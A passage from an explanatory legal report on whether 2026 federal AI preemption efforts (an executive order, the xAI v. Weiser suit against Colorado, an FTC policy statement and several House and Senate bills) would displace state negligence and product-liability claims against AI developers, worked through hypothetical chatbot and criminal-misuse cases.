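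Trump also specified in Section 9 that he did not intend the order to create a right that a party could enforce in court against the government or "any other person". A developer facing a negligence suit would therefore gain nothing by citing the order and would still have to identify a federal statute or regulation that conflicts with the claim.

The order targets "State AI laws" without defining the term and never mentions negligence, product liability or the common law. Even if the task force wanted to attack tort law, it would have trouble finding someone to sue. A court that finds a statute invalid usually orders the responsible official to stop enforcing it, but injured people enforce negligence law themselves, one case at a time. The Justice Department could file a brief supporting a developer in such a case, but the judge would still need a federal statute or regulation to find the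 claim preempted.

### The suit against Colorado

The order named only one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205, a statute against "algorithmic discrimination". The statute required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending, and it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to have a court strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

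According to the docket and case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI brought six claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law pressured companies to adjust their systems by race and other characteristics, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accusing such laws of imposing "woke DEI ideology" on AI products. None of xAI's claims alleges preemption by a federal statute or regulation.

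Enforcement stopped almost at once, when Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Weiser on April 27 from enforcing the law or opening investigations under it. The order covers any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Weiser had agreed to the halt, and the judge justified it by the savings in cost and effort, without considering whether the law was constitutional. Jung still counts it as the task force's first victory.

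Colorado then replaced the statute, as Sequeira (2026) reported in mid-July in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to document their systems and requires businesses to notify people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them.

Its liability provision covers suits for unlawful discrimination under existing state law. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a filing by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that the provision divides fault between the developer and the business using the system. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. The law creates no new private right to sue.

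Judge Chung's order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so Weiser can't yet enforce the new law either. xAI must request its injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and Weiser proposed rules on August 11. By mid-November xAI had not filed the request, and the court had not ruled on any of the claims.

The case offers little guidance on common-law claims. It concerns an AI-specific statute that a state official enforces, and the order binds that official without mentioning private plaintiffs. The Justice Department could join automatically only because a federal civil rights statute lets it intervene in equal protection cases that it certifies as important. That statute would not let it join an ordinary wrongful death suit.

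xAI's free speech claim is the part most likely to matter elsewhere. If a court held that a model's outputs are protected speech, developers would cite the ruling when users sued over harmful conversations. That would be a defense under the First Amendment, however, and Congress would not need to pass a preemption law for a developer to raise it.

### Could an FTC or FCC action help a defendant?

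Section 7 led to the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commission proposed by a vote of 2–0. The FTC reasons that AI companies have led consumers to expect the most accurate output possible, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another objective deceives them. A state law that required such steering would then conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law as an example in its announcement, saying the law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

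Some companies may welcome this theory because it could give them a federal argument against state AI laws, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). In the hypothetical case, the company could try this argument against both of the family's claims. It might say that a duty to interrupt conversations about self-harm forces the chatbot to depart from what the user asked for.

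The argument fails because the FTC itself accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them clearly what its system is designed to do. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, concludes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that a company can therefore obey both laws by following the state's rule and disclosing that it does so. The chatbot company could announce that its product interrupts conversations about self-harm.

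If the crime was a cyberattack, the passer-by's claim is even safer, because the FTC exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity. Someone injured by a false medical answer would be asking for more accuracy, which doesn't conflict with the FTC's theory.

Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might go further and say a state law obstructs federal policy merely by giving developers a reason to alter outputs, even if they could disclose the change. The commission has already criticized Colorado's revised law because it could make developers liable for discrimination by their customers. Applied to tort law, this reasoning would threaten almost any damages award that led a developer to change its model. The argument would need much firmer support than a nonbinding policy statement, and Sayyed, citing *Wyeth*, expects courts to give the FTC's opinion little weight.

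Critics of the proposal disagree about whether a binding FTC rule could preempt state law where a statement could not. Sayyed describes formal rulemaking, with hearings and judicial review, as the lawful way to seek nationwide preemptive effect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation respond that better procedure can't give the FTC power that Congress never granted. They argue that the FTC may define particular deceptive practices but may not set national standards for AI outputs or override state AI laws in general. They have the stronger case against a general override. A narrow rule against one deceptive practice is more plausible, but it would block a tort claim only if the claim would require something the rule prohibited or otherwise obstruct the rule's purpose.

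An FCC disclosure standard could pose a greater risk to some claimants, because a valid regulation would have the force of law. If the FCC specified what developers must tell the public about their models, a developer accused of failing to warn users could argue, as Honda did about airbags, that the agency deliberately chose these requirements and that a jury may not add to them. Design-defect claims would be harder to defeat this way, since a disclosure standard would not govern how a company builds its model. The FCC would also have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI developers. The three advocacy groups quote the Supreme Court's warning in an earlier FCC case that without such a grant an agency "literally has no power to act".

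## The federal proposals of 2026 and what each leaves of tort law

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework*, a few pages of bullet points with the recommendations that Executive Order 14365 had requested. In Part VII, the administration asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws that protect children and consumers, but could no longer regulate AI development. The document does not mention negligence, product liability or the common law.

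Ordinary negligence law fits the exception for general laws, although the word "enforce" describes action by officials better than it describes a private lawsuit. Another bullet is a greater threat to some claimants because it would have Congress stop states from acting to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

### Does "penalize" include damages?

Lawyers usually distinguish a penalty, which punishes, from compensatory damages, which repay a loss. On that reading, a state could not fine a developer because a criminal had used its model, but the criminal's victim could still sue the developer for medical bills. Punitive damages would be more likely to be barred. Congress has also used broader language when it wanted to stop victims from suing. Its 2005 law protecting gun makers from suits over criminal misuse lists damages separately from fines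 and penalties.

A developer could reply that few state laws fine AI companies for third parties' crimes, so a clause limited to fines would achieve very little. It could add, following *Riegel*, that a damages award enforces a legal duty just as a fine does. The White House's dislike of litigation gives some support to reading the clause to cover damages. In its proposal's section on children, the White House warns Congress against "open-ended liability", though there it means liability under new federal standards.

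The victim could also argue that a negligence suit holds the company responsible for its own carelessness, not for the crime. The narrower reading of "penalize" is the better one, but a claimant could not safely rely on it. The recommendations have no legal force, so Congress could still settle the question by writing "damages" into a bill or expressly excluding them.

Senator Blackburn also published a discussion draft in March that would preempt some state AI laws but spare generally applicable law, including the common law. It would create federal liability for AI developers, so an injured person could have a federal claim as well as a state one. The draft therefore combines preemption with developer liability, whereas the White House wanted less state regulation and less litigation.

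### The June draft and its common-law clause

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, not yet introduced as a bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments. The draft combined federal safety rules for the most advanced models with a three-year ban on certain state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan had already faced significant criticism over the idea of preemption.

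Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after release. Under a savings clause, nothing in the section "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State".

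This wording resembles that of the boating statute in *Sprietsma*. "Any" is broader than the "a" that the Supreme Court partly relied on, but the draft still pairs "law" with "regulation", and its savings clause is just as direct. Ordinary negligence and design claims would therefore survive the ban, even if the alleged mistake happened during training. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise concludes that states would keep control of product liability.

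The savings clause resembles an older one that failed to preserve a common-law suit. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 said it would not "abridge or alter" the remedies "now existing" at common law. A company that shipped cotton seed later sued a railroad for charging an unreasonable rate. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Abilene Cotton Oil* (1907), the Supreme Court rejected the suit because letting juries set their own rates would have destroyed the Act's system of uniform published rates. The June draft creates much less that a jury verdict could contradict. It also omits the word "now", which makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to save only the common-law remedies that existed when the bill passed.

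State statutes were less secure. Some commentators thought the ban would reach only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubted that a court would read it so narrowly. No existing preemption statute uses the ban's phrase, "specifically regulating", so he compared it with the nearest alternatives and found it narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject.

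Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law that claims to govern a chatbot's operation could be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining the model. For this reason, he was unsure whether the draft would override Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar child safety laws, but he was nearly certain that it would override Colorado's new SB 26-189.

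### Immunity for the auditors

The savings clause applied only to "this section", so it did not protect tort law from the rest of the bill. Section 112 would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors and given the auditors immunity from suits over catastrophes involving the models they had checked. An injured person could overcome the immunity only by proving willful misconduct in federal court with clear and convincing evidence. An auditor who had followed the federal rules could not, "as a matter of law", be guilty of such misconduct.

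The drafters borrowed this test from a federal law that protects makers and providers of emergency medical products. They left in a reference to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim, which makes no sense for AI. The victim could still sue the developer, but if the developer could not pay, the victim would usually have nobody else to sue.

Under Illinois law, AI companies pay their own auditors, and Bullock thinks little except possible tort liability would discourage them from choosing lenient ones. The June draft would have relied instead on federal licensing and rules against conflicts of interest. That may work better, but only if the Commerce Department enforces the rules, and Bullock questioned how seriously it would take the job.

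### The FRONTIER Act of July

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the June draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* still promised a uniform national standard, but only for transparency, auditing and reporting about catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

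In those areas, Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Its main targets are the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, all named in the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Unlike the June ban, this one has no expiry date.

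The change had mixed effects on tort law. The sponsors removed the clause on common-law remedies and added the word "requirement", which in *Riegel* included common-law duties. But they kept an exception for generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". Negligence law should meet that condition, and a long-standing duty of care should not count as a "new" obligation.

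The narrow subject matter also preserves most claims, because a suit over one chatbot conversation does not concern catastrophic-risk reporting. A failure-to-warn claim after a mass attack would be harder to sustain. The victims might argue that the developer should have disclosed its model's dangerous capabilities, and the developer could answer that Congress had reserved such disclosures for federal rules. The bill also kept the auditors' immunity.

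Section 9 specifically protects state laws that shield minors from AI, including laws on "content promoting self-harm". The July bill would therefore protect the hypothetical family's claim under the state's chatbot statute better than the June draft would, but it would protect their negligence claim slightly less.

### Proposals for a federal floor

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block dangerous models, and an override of state AI laws. Injured people could get compensation under the federal duty only if they could enforce it themselves. If only federal officials could enforce it, and the bill also overrode the common law, injured people would be worse off than before.

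On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked senators for a federal floor that would let states keep stricter rules. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition warned against trading "strong state laws" for "weaker federal standards". The letter focuses on regulation and does not discuss damages suits.

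Democrats addressed liability more directly in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat circulated a draft on October 7 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. On the same day, Senator Cantwell presented a plan on catastrophic risks.

Two House proposals followed on November 19. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" and promised that states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2,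 Targeted News Service reported.

The SAFE AI Act would leave state law alone and also create new liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also cover the MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. They found that none of the three bills preempts stronger state laws.

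A federal license for AI models could preempt tort suits, as FDA approval of a medical device did in *Riegel*. The risk would be much smaller if Congress left out an express preemption clause, as it did for prescription drugs, the products at issue in *Wyeth*.

None of these proposals, including the October draft, had become law by early December 2026, and the September talks had not yet led to a law either. The White House's recommendations were only advice, and Blackburn's text and the June draft were discussion drafts. The July bill had gone to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September 9. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about her revision, but he had not joined it. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

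### The three claims in 2026

The table shows how the March, June and November proposals would apply to the earlier hypothetical case, assuming that state law would otherwise allow each claim and that Congress had enacted the White House's bullet points.

| Claim | White House, March | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Trahan revision and SAFE AI Act, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Family: negligence and defective design | Probably survives as general law. **Open:** whether a design claim regulates "AI development". | Survives under the common-law clause. | Survives, because states may exceed the federal minimum. |
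| (b) Family: state chatbot statute | At risk, because the statute singles out AI. **Open:** what counts as an "undue burden". | Probably survives if the company can comply without retraining the model. **Open:** how courts would read "specifically regulating". | Survives. |
| (c) Passer-by: negligence over a criminal's misuse | **Open:** whether "penalize" includes damages. | Survives under the common-law clause. | Survives. **Open:** whether the SAFE AI Act's own liability rule covers a model that did what a criminal asked. |

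### What a savings clause may not protect

Even a clearly written savings clause can leave two kinds of claim open to preemption. The first is a claim that conflicts with a federal standard. Suppose a federal privacy rule forbade chatbot companies to keep records of minors' conversations. The family could not win by arguing that the company should have stored months of messages and looked for signs of distress, because the company could not have done that and obeyed the federal rule. The family could still argue that the chatbot should have responded better to each message as it arrived.

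Under *Geier*, a claim that a developer should have used a particular safeguard may also be preempted if a federal agency deliberately left developers a choice of safeguards. Claimants would be safer if Congress specified that federal rules are minimum standards, and safer still if it ruled out implied preemption. ARI proposes ruling it out, so that federal law would not displace state statutory or common-law claims "by implication".

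State statutes that set liability rules for AI are also at risk of preemption. A clause that preserves common-law remedies does not protect a right to sue created by statute, and a clause that preserves generally applicable laws does not cover a law written for AI developers. A statute making AI companies strictly liable for certain injuries might therefore be preempted, even though a court could adopt the same rule as common law.

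### Compliance as evidence

A federal safety standard can help a developer defend a lawsuit without barring it. Under the usual American rule, adopted in the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a jury deciding whether a product was defective may consider the company's compliance with a safety regulation. Compliance does not settle the question, because the regulation may be out of date or may address a different danger.

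In the hypothetical case, the company might show the jury that a federally licensed auditor had approved its safety plan. The family could reply that the auditor was looking for mass-casualty risks and never examined how the chatbot spoke to a distressed teenager. If the company had broken its own published plan, the family could use that as evidence of carelessness. But if federal law preempted the claim, a judge could dismiss it before a jury heard any of this.

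Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, a manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable, but only if the standard governed the risk that caused the injury. The claimant can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the standard was inadequate. ARI opposes even this protection for AI companies and wants Congress to specify that following federal rules does not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability".

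### Courts could change the law while legislatures could not

Preempting AI-specific statutes while sparing the common law would shift power from state legislatures to state courts. Judges could still decide what AI developers owe the public, but legislators could not revise those decisions with a statute aimed at AI development. Legislators would have to write a law that covers all software or wait for the preemption to expire.

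The judges would have some help from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that began a project in 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. The institute's work is not binding, but it can be very influential. After it endorsed strict liability for defective products in the 1960s, most states adopted the idea, largely through their courts. Its AI project could likewise lead judges to recognize a new duty that their state's legislature had no power to enact.

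Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which proposes its own federal law, would rely on courts for now. It argues that existing common law already holds AI companies accountable and will probably work well for several years, though it may eventually need major changes. However, courts can act only when someone sues, often years after the injury, and a ruling on one chatbot may offer little guidance on the next product. A legislature can respond sooner and can also require insurance or create a compensation fund.

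In the areas it covered, the July bill would have barred states from imposing new "obligations" on developers but not from reducing their liability. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would probably have survived because it offers protection to developers that choose to publish a safety plan.

### If Congress wrote the liability rules itself

Congress could also write liability rules directly, and two bills from 2025 show how much the results might differ. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. The text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would extend liability to both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, create a federal right to sue, and limit contract terms that let companies escape liability. It would override state law only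 where the two conflict, and states could provide stronger protection.

According to the bill's findings, reproduced on Congress.wiki, a federal product liability framework would make legal outcomes more predictable for individuals and industry. The family in the hypothetical case would gain a federal design claim. It is less certain that the passer-by would. The bill defines a claimant as "any person" who brings a liability action, but its section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer", and the passer-by never used the product.

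Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the RISE Act. She proposed to protect developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use an AI product to serve clients and the product makes an error. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. Developers that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection.

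Lummis reasons that a trained professional who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it. That is fair when the professional could have noticed the error, but even a careful doctor would miss some errors. The patient might then be unable to recover from anyone, since the doctor was not negligent and the developer was immune. The RISE Act would not affect any of the three hypothetical claims, because neither the boy nor the criminal was a professional serving a client.

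Neither bill had become law by December 2026. The Senate has been more willing to create rights to sue people who misuse AI. On January 13, 2026, it passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).
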